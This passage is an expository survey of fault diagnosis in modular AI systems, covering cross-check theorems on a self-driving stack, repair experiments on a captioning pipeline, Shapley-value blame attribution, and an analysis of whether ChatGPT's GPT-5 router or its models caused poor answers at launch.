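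Comparing outputs over time can raise the number of faults that cross-checks can identify. Three of the modules publish results 100 times a second, and at any one instant their cross-checks can identify one fault. Antonante and colleagues show that cross-checks over three successive instants, with extra tests of whether results at different instants are consistent, can identify three faults. This gain is smaller than it sounds, because a single module that is wrong at all three instants counts as three faults.

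### Diagnostic graphs

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2023), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, developed the approach further and tested it on a complete obstacle-detection system. They distinguish faults in a module from faults in its output. A monitor can compare outputs directly but can rarely observe whether a module itself is working. A moving car has to identify which outputs to distrust, while a designer or an accident investigator wants to know which module was at fault.

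A failure mode is a specific way a module or an output can go wrong, such as a camera output missing an obstacle. In the terminology used so far, an active failure mode is a fault. Even without a bug or broken hardware, a neural network is faulty if it misreads an unusual image. An output is correct if it matches the actual scene, which is easier to establish than the right route for a prompt, at least in a simulator.

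A diagnostic graph has a node for each failure mode and a node for each relation between failure modes. Some relations come from tests. The graph links each test to the failure modes it checks, which are called its scope. Other relations come from prior knowledge, such as the rule that a module must be faulty if its output is wrong.

The paper then gives a general rule for when faults are identifiable. Let syndrome(A) be the set of all syndromes that could result when exactly the failure modes in A are active. The tests can identify up to t active failure modes if and only if

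syndrome(A₁) ∩ syndrome(A₂) = ∅

for every two different sets A₁ and A₂ with at most t members each. In other words, no syndrome may have two explanations within the limit.

The paper's small example has a lidar detector, a camera detector and a fusion module that combines their results. One test compares the lidar obstacles with the camera obstacles, and another compares the camera obstacles with the fused ones. Assume that a module is faulty exactly when its output is wrong, and that each test fails whenever at least one of the outputs it compares is wrong. If both tests fail, there are five possible explanations:

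- the camera alone is faulty;
- the camera and the lidar are faulty;
- the camera and the fusion module are faulty;
- the lidar and the fusion module are faulty;
- all three are faulty.

If the camera is faulty, two failure modes are active, one for the module and one for its output. The other explanations require four or six. If at most two can be active, a faulty camera is the only possible explanation. Reiter's theory would give two minimal diagnoses, {camera} and {lidar, fusion}. The limit rules out the second, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption that at most two failure modes are active.

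The example also assumes that the fusion module can give a correct result when one of its inputs is wrong. If it instead copies the camera's mistake, the camera's obstacles and the fused obstacles agree, and only the test between lidar and camera fails, just as it would if the lidar alone were wrong. A single mistake has then activated four failure modes, which is over the limit, and the simplest explanation is incorrectly a lidar fault. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (Orf, Ochs and colleagues, 2024), which describes work on driverless shuttle buses, draws a related distinction. Checking later data against earlier data in a pipeline assumes that the earlier data are sound, while comparing independent sources avoids this assumption but focuses less on any particular part of the system.

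### How reliable the tests are

Antonante and colleagues define three types of test, which differ in the results they can return when something in their scope is wrong. The last column of the table gives the number of active failure modes that the tests in their main experiment could always identify under each assumption.

| Type of test | Nothing in scope is wrong | Some of the scope is wrong | Everything in scope is wrong | Guaranteed limit |
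|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Pass | Fail | Fail | 5 |
| Weak-OR | Pass | Fail | Pass or fail | 3 |
| Weaker-OR | Pass | Pass or fail | Pass or fail | 0 |

A comparison between two object classifiers is naturally a Weak-OR test. If only one gives the wrong label, they disagree and the test fails. If both are wrong, the test may still pass, because they may give the same wrong label. The three-condition theorem also holds for Weak-OR tests that each compare two things.

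Weaker-OR tests are the easiest to build, but they don't guarantee that any fault will be identified. Every test could pass while a failure mode is active, producing the same syndrome as a system with no faults. When a test does fail, something in its scope must be faulty, because none of the three test types allows false alarms.

Real tests produce false alarms, so the paper also defines a probabilistic version called Noisy-OR. For each failure mode i in a test's scope, the test has a probability dᵢ of detecting the mode when it is active and a probability aᵢ of raising a false alarm when it is inactive. The probability that the test passes is the product of (1 − dᵢ) for every active mode and (1 − aᵢ) for every inactive one. For example, a test with two failure modes in its scope, each with a 90% detection probability and a 5% false-alarm probability, passes about 90% of the time when neither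 mode is active, 9.5% when one is, and 1% when both are.

The Weak-OR type allows a second fault to hide the first, but this formula leaves that out. Under Noisy-OR, a second fault makes the test less likely to pass, as long as detection is more likely than a false alarm. When two classifiers make the same mistake, however, the second mistake makes the test more likely to pass.

### Three ways to identify the faults

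A monitor must work out from a syndrome which failure modes are active. The simplest of the paper's three methods looks for the smallest set of active failure modes consistent with the test results and the prior rules. With Weaker-OR tests, every failed test must have at least one active mode in its scope, and every module with a wrong output must be faulty. A standard integer-programming solver can find this set. The method is close to Reiter's search for hitting sets, but it looks for the fewest faults overall. It also ignores passed tests, because a pass doesn't rule out any fault under Weaker-OR.

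The second method uses a factor graph, which represents the joint probability of all the failure modes as a product of smaller functions, one for each relation. Training on labeled examples sets the parameters, and the belief propagation algorithm then searches for the most probable combination of active failure modes. Unlike the first method, this one can treat a passed test as evidence against a failure and a failed test as a false alarm.

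A graph neural network learns to classify each failure mode directly as active or inactive. It has a node for every failure mode and every test, and neighboring nodes repeatedly exchange numerical messages before the network classifies the failure modes. Antonante and colleagues tried four network designs.

All three methods require information about which outputs each test compares, but not about how the perception modules work inside.

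### The experiment on Apollo

The test-bed was version 7 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software, which drove a simulated Lincoln sedan in the LGSVL simulator. The monitor covered four modules: the lidar, camera and radar detectors, and the module that fuses their results. Each module had one failure mode, and its output had three: a missing or non-existent obstacle, an obstacle more than 2.5 meters out of place, and an obstacle with the wrong label. That made 16 failure modes. Each of the six pairs of outputs had three tests, for a total of 18. For instance, the test for missing obstacles failed if the two outputs contained different numbers of obstacles in the area that both sensors could see.

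The team designed ten difficult driving scenarios and varied the time of day and the weather. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked truck. Another recreated an accident in Taiwan in which a Tesla hit an overturned truck, and in a third, two turkeys walked into the road. Apollo made mistakes of its own in these scenes, so the team did not have to inject faults. They identified the mistakes using the simulator's record of the true obstacles. The tests ran every 0.3 seconds and produced 1,650 samples, of which 1,320 were for training and 165 for the final test.

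The team also tried two simple baselines. One marked everything in the scope of a failed test as faulty. The other used a fixed ranking of reliability (radar, then fusion, then lidar, then camera) and marked only the lowest-ranked module in each failed test as faulty. The table shows the percentage of failure modes whose status each method identified correctly.

| Method | All failure modes | Outputs | Modules |
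|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3 | 96.7 | 83.0 |
| Best graph neural network (GraphSAGE) | 92.8 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Blame the lowest-ranked module | 92.4 | 94.7 | 85.6 |
| Smallest consistent fault set | 91.1 | 93.7 | 83.2 |
| Blame everything in scope | 84.9 | 89.1 | 72.1 |

The factor graph had the best overall accuracy, but the fixed ranking of which sensors usually make mistakes was slightly better at identifying faulty modules than any of the more elaborate methods. When the monitor combined two successive instants, the factor graph was also better at identifying faulty modules, with 83.7% against 82.7% for the ranking.

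These accuracy percentages overstate how well the methods identify faults, because most failure modes are inactive most of the time. On outputs, the factor graph found 67% of the active failure modes, and 85% of those it reported were active. Together with its accuracy of 96.7%, these figures imply that about 7% of the output failure modes were active. A monitor that never reported a failure would therefore have been about 93% accurate on outputs, almost as accurate as the method that looks for the smallest fault set.

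The split between training and test data may also have favored the learned methods. Antonante and colleagues divided the samples at random and acknowledge that this may have put samples taken 0.3 seconds apart on different sides of the split. A car's surroundings change little in that time, so some test samples were probably nearly identical to training samples.

The methods ranked differently at detecting whether any fault was present. The simple baselines and the smallest-set method were right in 89% of samples, because they report a fault whenever any test fails. The factor graph was right in only 77%, because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. An operator could reasonably use a simple rule to detect that something is wrong and the factor graph to identify the likely faults.

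### When modules make the same mistake

In a separate scenario that was not in the monitor's training data, a deer crossed the road ahead of the car. The radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so the test comparing them failed. The factor graph correctly identified the camera's mistake 7.19 seconds before the collision. At its speed, the car could have stopped in 1.4 seconds if something had acted on the alarm.

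As the car got closer, the deer moved out of the radar's field of view. It was now visible to the lidar and the camera, but both detectors missed it. Because their outputs agreed, the syndrome showed no failed tests. The alarm stopped for the few meters where perception was worst, until the radar picked up the deer again.

This was partly a gap in the tests, since a better test could have predicted that an obstacle which had just left the radar's view was probably still there. But the more general problem is that two detectors can make the same mistake. According to the paper, if two classifiers learned from similar data and both give the same wrong label, comparing them can't reveal the error.

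Suppose each of two detectors misses 5% of obstacles. If their misses are independent, both detectors miss 0.25% of obstacles. If half of each detector's misses are shared, both miss 2.5%, ten times as many. Testing each detector alone would not reveal this difference, because each misses 5% in both cases.

A third detector does not necessarily help, and a shared mistake can even lead the monitor to identify the wrong module as faulty. If two detectors miss the deer and the third detects it, the explanation with the fewest faults is that the third has reported an obstacle that isn't there. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee doesn't cover this case, because three units can identify only one fault and a shared blind spot produces two. More generally, a monitor built to identify t faults can be wrong when one common cause affects more than t modules. In Apollo, the lidar and camera detectors'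 failure to detect the deer activated two failure modes in the modules and two in their outputs, which exceeds the Weak-OR limit of three.

In theory, therefore, adding modules increases the number of identifiable faults, but in practice it helps only if the new modules make different mistakes. Radar was useful in the deer scenario because it senses the world differently and, in Apollo, relies on a detector built into the sensor. A second camera network trained on the same images would meet the same conditions in the theorem but might have missed the deer too. The same concern applies to a module that checks itself. Orf and colleagues point out that self-diagnosis has access to more internal information but can be overconfident and share the component's faults.

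### Finding a fault without redundant modules

Some later work tries to diagnose faults without modules whose outputs can be compared. In *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) object that diagnostic graphs depend on redundant sensors, which can be expensive. Their method predicts the results of reliability tests on a single perception system under each possible fault, then compares these predictions with the actual results. One test counts the recognizable points in a camera image. A low count could mean that a sensor is damaged or that the camera is facing a featureless surface, so the prediction has to account for the robot's position and orientation.

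The robot can also move to learn more, as controllers do in active diagnosis. In the paper's demonstration, a space robot exploring an asteroid turns to the orientation that best distinguishes between the remaining explanations, with a penalty for straying too far from its mission. This removes the need for a second sensor, but engineers must list the faults in advance and learn how the tests behave under each, for example by staging the faults in controlled experiments. The method also assumes that only one fault is present at a time.

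When modules work in sequence, one may do badly only because its input was wrong. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing driving systems in simulation, measures the error of each module separately. To evaluate the prediction module, which forecasts how other vehicles will move, it shifts the vehicles' true paths by the perception module's errors and compares the forecasts with the shifted paths. The measured error is then only what the prediction module adds.

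In January 2026, *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* reported that existing tools could trace a failure to a module or find a wrong configuration setting, but no automated tool could pinpoint the lines of code responsible. In July, *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented HINT, a tool that first identifies the faulty module and then searches its code. Language-model agents propose a module and check whether its output made sense given its inputs, the map and what happened next. They then judge whether the module's odd behavior caused the failure, resulted from an earlier fault, was a reaction to one, or was a coincidence.

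Because of a real bug in Apollo, a car failed to overtake a nearly stationary vehicle although there was enough room. The planning module decided to stay behind because the prediction module had wrongly forecast that the other vehicle would get in the way. The cause was an incorrect condition in one filter, in a module with more than 29,000 lines of code. There was no second prediction module to compare with, but the forecast could be checked against the recording, which showed that the other vehicle had barely moved. Checking against later events works for an investigation but comes too late for a monitor in the car.

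HINT's end-to-end accuracy on real bugs was 77.8% on Class@5, which appears to count a success when the faulty class of code is among the top five suggestions. The tool starts from a known failure, so it does not address detection. Unlike the theorem, it gives no guarantee about how many faults can be identified.

### Comparing experts behind a router

None of these papers covers a router that chooses between experts, so the rest of this section is derived from the theorem. Suppose an operator sends the same query to several experts that should each be able to answer it, and compares the answers. Assume that a right answer always differs from a wrong one, and that the operator can tell when two answers mean the same thing.

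With two experts, the first condition gives 2 ≥ 2t + 1, so t is zero. If their answers differ, at least one expert is wrong, but the comparison isn't enough to identify which. With three experts and all three comparisons, t is one. If two agree and the third differs, and at most one expert is wrong, then the third is the wrong one. If all three differ, at least two are wrong, and the comparisons aren't enough to determine whether any of them is right. Identifying two wrong experts takes at least five experts.

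None of these comparisons tests the router. Its output is a choice, such as "send this to A", and an expert's answer contains nothing to compare that choice with. An operator who sends the query to every expert also bypasses the router. If we add the router to the list of components, no other unit tests it, so the second condition fails even for t = 1. The cross-checks then can't identify even one fault, though they could with the three experts alone.

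If the operator installed more routers and compared their choices, disagreement would not prove that one was faulty, because two different choices can both be right if either expert would have answered well. Zheng and colleagues describe a component with a similar role in Apollo, a selector that decides whether the car is, for example, following a lane or at an intersection, and assembles a suitable series of processing steps. Comparing lists of obstacles does not test that decision either.

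Cross-checking experts can still provide indirect evidence about the router. If the log shows that the router chose A, and the comparison shows that A was wrong while B and C were right, then choosing B or C would have produced a better answer. Whether the router was at fault still depends on whether the query belonged to A's domain.

The assumption that every expert can answer the query is also hard to satisfy. The theorem requires healthy components to pass when they check one another, but a healthy expert in tax law may well give a wrong answer about chemistry. Comparisons are therefore most useful where the experts' abilities overlap, whereas routers are most useful when those abilities differ. Experts with overlapping abilities may have learned from much the same data, in which case they are also likely to share mistakes.

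## An image-captioning pipeline: repairing one component at a time

Cross-checks need several modules that do the same job. When components do different jobs in sequence, an engineer can correct one component's output by hand, run the rest of the system on the correction, and see whether the final result improves. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) tried this on a photo-captioning system that is now long obsolete. The experiment was possible because ordinary people could do each component's work.

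### The experiment

The captioning system had three components, which its designers had trained separately:

- The visual detector listed words for the objects and activities in an image, each with a confidence score. It knew only 1,000 words.
- The language model turned those words into 500 likely captions, without access to the image.
- The reranker compared the captions with the image and chose the best match.

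Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, simulated better components by correcting the outputs of the existing ones. To repair the detector, they deleted wrong words from its list and added missing ones. To repair the language model, they marked captions that were clumsy or made no sense, and the researchers removed these. To repair the reranker, they picked the best captions from its top ten. After each repair, the later components ran again on the corrected output, and workers rated the new caption from 1 to 5. A caption counted as satisfactory if a majority of its ratings were 4 or 5.

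The test set had 1,000 images. At the start, 57.8% of them had satisfactory captions.

| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points | Gain relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | 50% |

The paper reports improvements of 18%, 3% and 27%, which are relative increases in the number of satisfactory captions. Repairing the detector raised that number from 578 to 680, which is an 18% increase but a net gain of about 10% of the images.

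The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, but the experiment pointed to the reranker. However, a large gain from repairing a component doesn't mean the component caused most of the failures. The reranker comes last, so a person doing its job can pass over any caption that contains one of the detector's mistakes. The small gain from repairing the language model is also hard to interpret, because the workers could only remove its bad captions, while a better language model would also have written good ones.

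For 19.2% of the images, most workers found no suitable caption in the top ten, so no reranker could have succeeded with those candidates. Even with all three repairs, 131 of the 1,000 images lacked a satisfactory caption. In one failure, the picture showed a guitar, but "guitar" was not in the system's vocabulary. This resembles a coverage gap, since no component could have supplied the word.

### Shared responsibility for one caption

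One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model put the word into an implausible sentence, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the word's low score. Nushi and colleagues call this entanglement. Each component contributed to the mistake, and they conclude that nobody can separate the contributions.

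Reiter's theory requires each component to be either normal or abnormal. An engineer could meet this requirement by setting a threshold, for instance by calling the detector faulty whenever it scores an absent object above 0.5. The detector would then be at fault for the blender. With a threshold of 0.6 it would not be, even though the system and the caption would be the same.

### Repairs that make the result worse

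Another picture showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector's list wrongly included "computer". After workers corrected the list, the caption got worse. The language model rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely, so it produced a caption about a person instead. Nushi and colleagues call this non-monotonic error, where a better output from one component can lead to a worse result from the system.

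The same problem limited how much it helped to correct activities, such as "holding". Correcting only the objects in the detector's lists raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, while correcting only the activities lowered it slightly, to 57.1%. That drop of seven images in 1,000 could be chance, but the paper also describes a cause. The language model sometimes couldn't form a sensible sentence from a corrected activity and wrote captions like "A woman holding an office".

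*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that such problems can persist even after engineers retrain the later components on the corrected output. The test system estimated distances from a pair of camera images and passed the estimates to a car detector. A new training method reduced the distance model's average error from 1.28 to 1.21 on the researchers' chosen measure, but the car detector's accuracy score fell from 39.91 to 38.75, even after retraining. The new distance model was better at short distances but worse at long ones, and most of the cars were far away.

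When Wu and colleagues supplied perfect distances instead, the score rose to 68.06. A complete repair can help a lot even though a partial one does harm. This is a reason for caution about the captioning results, because they come from human corrections that a real upgrade might not match. Nushi and colleagues suggest testing imperfect repairs by applying only some of the workers' corrections.

Errors can also cancel. Wu and colleagues construct an example in which two models make complementary mistakes, and a third learns to combine their outputs into perfect answers. Making one of the first two models perfect removes information the third was using, so the system gets worse.

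### The interaction between two repairs

To describe such cases, let v(0) be the percentage of good captions with no repair, v(D) the percentage with only the detector repaired, v(L) with only the language model repaired, and v(DL) with both. The joint effect of the two repairs is then

v(DL) − v(0) = [v(D) − v(0)] + [v(L) − v(0)] + I

where I is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that the two single effects leave out. Rearranging gives I = v(DL) − v(D) − v(L) + v(0).

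Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of captions are good at the start, 60% after repairing only the detector, 52% after repairing only the language model, and 80% after repairing both. The single repairs add 10 and 2 points, while the joint repair adds 30. The interaction is therefore 18 points, more than the two single effects combined. Neither repair produces those 18 points alone, because they require both better word lists and a language model that can use them.

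An interaction can also be negative. If a failure occurs only when two errors are both present, correcting either one prevents it. Each repair alone then has an effect of 1, as do both together, so I is −1. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which applies this kind of analysis to language-model agents by re-running their steps, points out that the single effects add up to about 2 for one failure. If one step has already been redone, redoing the other seems to have an effect of about 0.

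The router R and experts A and B from the earlier example can also interact. This is a derivation, since none of these papers treats that system. Suppose R sends a query from A's domain to B, B answers it badly, and A would have failed on it too. Repairing R alone sends the query to A, which gets it wrong. Repairing A alone changes nothing, because the query still goes to B. The answer is good only if both are repaired, so I = +1. When the route label is visible, Reiter's theory gives {R} as the only minimal diagnosis. R is indeed faulty, but an engineer who repaired only R would see no improvement on this query.

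### Dividing the joint effect

In the invented example, how much of the 30-point gain belongs to each component? Each of these rules distributes all 30 points:

| Rule | Detector | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the detector first and credit each repair with the gain it adds | 10 | 20 |
| Repair the language model first and credit each repair with the gain it adds | 28 | 2 |
| Average the two orders | 19 | 11 |
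| Split the total equally | 15 | 15 |

The rules use the same four measurements but give different answers even about which component matters more. Weitze (2025) argues in *Causal Attribution Bounds* that this ambiguity is unavoidable, and proposes that each cause receive its individual effect plus any share, from none to all, of the additional effect the causes produce together. The detector's contribution is then anywhere from 10 to 28 points and the language model's anywhere from 2 to 20, as long as the two add up to 30. More data would make the four percentages more precise but would not narrow these ranges, because each range is as wide as the interaction.

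Averaging over the orders gives the Shapley value. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*, L. S. Shapley introduced it in 1953 to work out what each player could expect from a cooperative game. For n components, component i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S of components that leaves out i, |S| is the number of components in S, and v(S) is the system's performance with exactly the components in S repaired. The second bracket is what repairing i adds once those in S are already repaired. The first is the proportion of all repair orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

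The Shapley value is popular partly because it is the only rule with a certain set of properties. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list three besides the requirement that the shares add up to the total:

- Symmetry: components that always add the same amount get equal shares.
- Dummy: a component that never adds anything gets nothing.
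- Additivity: if two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

Without additivity, other rules are possible. One assigns nothing to components that never affect the result and splits the total equally among the rest, which produces the 15 and 15 in the table. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient", but that is a weak reason for using it to assign blame to components.

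Other properties may matter more to people who manage a system. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) want a rule that never gives an agent more blame for switching to behavior that improves the team's result. They prove that no rule can guarantee this while also distributing the whole loss, treating equal contributors equally and sparing those who contributed nothing. The Shapley value does not guarantee agents an incentive to improve. In one of their simulations, an agent that could override its partner's moves could receive less Shapley blame with an inaccurate model of its partner than with an accurate one.

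Blaming each agent only for what it could have improved alone preserves the incentive, but can mean that no agent is blamed for a failure. In another simulation, success required at least two of four agents to change their choices. No agent could have improved the result alone, so this rule gave all four zero blame.

Choosing to use Shapley values still leaves decisions about how to calculate them. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, report that different ways of setting up the calculation for a model's input features give very different results. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a duplicate of one feature can change the other features' shares. The results of a repair study could similarly depend on whether object detection and activity detection count as one component or two, and on whether "repaired" means corrected by a person or replaced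 with a newer model.

A Shapley value is therefore a convention for dividing a measured effect among components. It can help when a team needs one number per component, but it does not reveal a division that was already present in the system. Weitze also notes that people can often make the best decision without dividing the effect. An engineer who knows that the possible repairs lead to 60%, 52% or 80% good captions can compare those results with what the repairs cost.

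### How large interactions are in practice

The captioning study does not report enough results to calculate Shapley values. Three components allow eight combinations of repairs, and the paper covers five, omitting the three pairs. The total interaction can still be calculated by subtracting the sum of the single gains, 27.5 points, from the joint gain of 29.1, which leaves 1.6 points. With 1,000 images, that is about the standard error of one reported percentage, so the total interaction may be close to zero.

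Interactions on individual images can be large even when their average is small, because they can cancel. Among images whose captions start out bad, one that needs both of two repairs has an interaction of +1, and one that either repair alone would fix has an interaction of −1. With equal numbers of each, the average is zero, even though no single-component explanation is adequate for any of these images. Percentages over a test set can help a team decide what to improve next, but they don't establish which component caused a particular error, such as the blender.

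Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components added to a more recent kind of system, a language-model agent. The components were planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, which prompts the model to evaluate its own work. The agent used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to answer questions that require combining several facts. Tool use had a Shapley value of +0.177 on a score from 0 to 1, and planning had −0.029, so adding planning lowered the score on average.

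A formula that gave each component a fixed effect, with no interactions, accounted for about 92% of the variation between the 32 subsets. Adding interactions between pairs made the formula less accurate at predicting subsets left out of the fitting. But reflection's effect depended on which other components were present. Its Shapley value was only +0.004, yet over ten repeated runs, adding it to tool use alone lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.193. Adding it to tool use with structured reasoning made almost no difference (0.215 to 0.220). With the stronger Claude Haiku 4.5, the combinations Liu tried all scored within 0.25 percentage points of one another, so there was little effect to divide among the components.

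### Disturbing the input instead

Repair experiments need someone who knows what each component should have produced. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, avoid this need by changing the input in ways that should not matter. Their tool adds fog, snow, blur or noise to an image, runs the system on both versions, and compares what each component did. Engineers write the comparison rules, called metamorphic relations. For example, a classifier should give the same label in both runs, and an object detector should not report new objects when fog is added.

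The test fails if any component breaks its rule, even if the system's final output is acceptable. The tool bases each component's score on how often that component broke its rule in failed tests, then divides each score by the total to get the component's share of the blame.

The main test was a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, with one object detector and five classifiers. The detector also acts as a router, because its labels determine which classifiers run. For instance, a speed-sign label activates the classifier that reads speed limits. Only two of the classifiers ran during the tests. The detector scored highest under every type of disturbance. In fog, it scored 0.45, against 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. These scores don't add up to one, as shares should, so they are safer to read as a ranking.

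The scoring method also does not distinguish routing faults from classification faults. If fog makes the detector miss a speed sign, the speed-sign classifier doesn't run. The published algorithm still adds a point to the classifier's score, although the detector was at fault.

Chowdhury and D'Souza also tested three image classifiers that vote on a label. The tool estimated each classifier's accuracy to within two percentage points without using the correct labels. It rated a custom network as the weakest, but VGG16 was slightly less accurate, at 79.84% compared with 80.00%. The third test measured how consistently a text-reading model handled distorted images, and the average score for the seven images in the published table was 0.607. The researchers did not plant a known fault in any of these tests to check whether the tool would find it.

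SETA's scoring algorithm counts rule violations by every component that ran, regardless of which came first, although Chowdhury and D’Souza write that SETA "pinpoints the earliest point of failure in the causal chain". They also warn that blaming the first component to fail may be misleading, and describe their scores as correlational.

Finding the earliest failure would require rules that catch every harmful error. If an early component makes a mistake that breaks no rule, the first visible violation will be in a later component that was only reacting to bad input. The original run also has to be a sound reference. If a detector mistakes a signal for a pole in both clear weather and fog, its outputs are consistent, so comparing the two runs won't expose the error.

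The earliest error may be the wrong one to repair, even when it is correctly identified. In the teddy bear picture, the first mistake was the detector's output of the word "computer", and removing that word made the caption worse.

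## ChatGPT's model router at the launch of GPT-5: a bad choice or a weak model

Researchers could inspect and correct each component's output in the captioning system, but most people who used ChatGPT in August 2025 saw only its answers. OpenAI had just replaced a long menu of models with GPT-5, a group of models behind a router, and many users thought the answers had become worse. Some blamed the router and others blamed the models.

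### The launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model that takes longer over harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router's choice depends on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needs tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions of the models answer the remaining questions. OpenAI trains the router continuously, using records of when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and which answers were correct.

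Users soon posted examples of GPT-5's mistakes. VentureBeat reported that it had wrongly answered whether 8.888 repeating equals 9 and had failed to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11. On August 8, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a post reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025) that the "autoswitcher" had broken for part of the previous day, and as a result GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". Altman promised to show users which model was answering and to make it easier to turn on the reasoning model manually. OpenAI was also adjusting the "decision boundary", which separates queries sent to the fast model from those sent to the reasoning model, so that users would get the right model more often.

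The post therefore describes two problems with the router. The outage was an ordinary fault, in which the router stopped working as designed. The change to the boundary suggests that the router had also been sending some queries to the wrong model while it was working as designed.

Other people thought the models were the main problem. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, quotes William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, who said that GPT-5 was "not noticeably better" than GPT-4. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* gives both explanations, that some queries had not reached the reasoning model and that the fast model seemed to be a much smaller advance than the reasoning model. The two problems make each other worse. If the fast model had been as good as the reasoning model, few users would have noticed the outage.

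The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* that some users suspected OpenAI of steering expensive requests to cheaper models. A router that did this would be working as OpenAI intended, but users would get the same poor answers as they would from a faulty one.

### What users could infer

When ChatGPT got 5.9 = x + 5.11 wrong, the router may have been down, so that the fast model received a problem meant for the reasoning model. A working router may instead have classified the problem as easy and sent it to the fast model. Or the reasoning model may have received the problem and got it wrong. The user sees the same wrong answer in all three cases, and collecting more wrong answers doesn't show which component failed.

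The outage lasted only part of one day, so it could not explain poor answers after the repair. But OpenAI was adjusting the decision boundary at about the same time as it repaired the switcher, so if GPT-5 seemed better on August 8, users could not tell which change was responsible. Altman's post also did not include the number of queries the outage had affected.

The promised label arrived within days. According to The Decoder, users could hover over the "Regenerate" button to see which model had written an answer. This let them rule out the router's choice of the fast model as the cause of a bad answer when the reasoning model had written it. They still couldn't tell whether the reasoning model would have improved on an answer from the fast model.

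To find out whether the router or the model caused a poor answer, a user could select the reasoning model by hand and ask again. This bypasses the router, like sending a query directly to an expert in the request-log example. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show that paying users could select "GPT-5 Thinking" from the first day. On August 12, OpenAI offered a choice of "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", which let users force the fast route as well. Typing "think hard about this" was a weaker test, because another poor answer could mean that the router had ignored the phrase.

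Even a label naming a single model might not describe the whole route. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whom Goldman interviewed, suspected but could not confirm that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, and that the combined answer could then contradict itself.

### Four possible outcomes for one query

Suppose we could run the same query on both models and grade each answer right or wrong. The router's choice would matter in only two of the four possible results, those where one model is right and the other is wrong.

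| Fast model | Reasoning model | Result if the router picks the fast model | Result if the router picks the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Success | Success |
| Succeeds | Fails | Success | Failure that rerouting would prevent |
| Fails | Succeeds | Failure that rerouting would prevent | Success |
| Fails | Fails | Failure on either route | Failure on either route |

The last row is a coverage gap. An ordinary user sees the result of only one route, so they can't tell which row a failed query belongs to. Running the query on the route the router did not take supplies the missing result.

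The same reasoning works for any number of models. Every failed query belongs to one of two groups: either no available model would have solved it, or some model would have but the router chose another. No query belongs to both groups. Every query that no model can solve also fails, whatever the router does. Therefore

failure rate = P(no model solves the query) + P(some model solves it, but the chosen one does not)

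where P is the share of all queries. The first term is the failure rate of an oracle router, an imaginary router that always picks a successful model if there is one. The second term is the difference between the real router's failure rate and the oracle's.

Altman's post did not include the counts needed for this calculation, so the numbers below are invented. They describe 1,000 queries, first with the router working and then during an outage that sends every query to the fast model.

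| Models that would succeed | Queries | Failures with a working router | Failures during the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the reasoning model | 200 | 50 | 200 |
| Only the fast model | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Neither | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 | 360 |

With a working router, the failure rate is 22%, made up of 16% that neither model solves and 6% that the other model would have solved. During the outage, the second share rises to 20%, which brings the failure rate to 36%. The system seems much less capable, although neither model has changed.

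A launch with weaker models and a perfect router would also have a 36% failure rate if 360 of the 1,000 queries were too hard for both models and the router sent each of the rest to a model that could solve it. A user who sees only good and bad answers couldn't distinguish this launch from the outage, but retrying the failed queries with the reasoning model would. The retry would correct 200 of the 360 failures after the outage and none with the weaker models.

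The working router in the example also leads to more failures than having no router and sending every query to the reasoning model, 220 compared with 200. The router might still be worthwhile because the fast model is quicker and cheaper, but then the right choice depends on more than accuracy. Moving the decision boundary to send more queries to the reasoning model would reduce the 50 failures in the second row and might increase the 10 in the third, but it would not change the 160.

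OpenAI's training data for the router supplies some of the missing results. When a user gets a poor answer, switches models and gets a good one, OpenAI learns how both models did. But users retry only when they notice a problem, and they may not notice that a confident answer is wrong. Preferences are a less direct signal, since a user may prefer a pleasant or quick answer to a correct one.

### When success is partly luck

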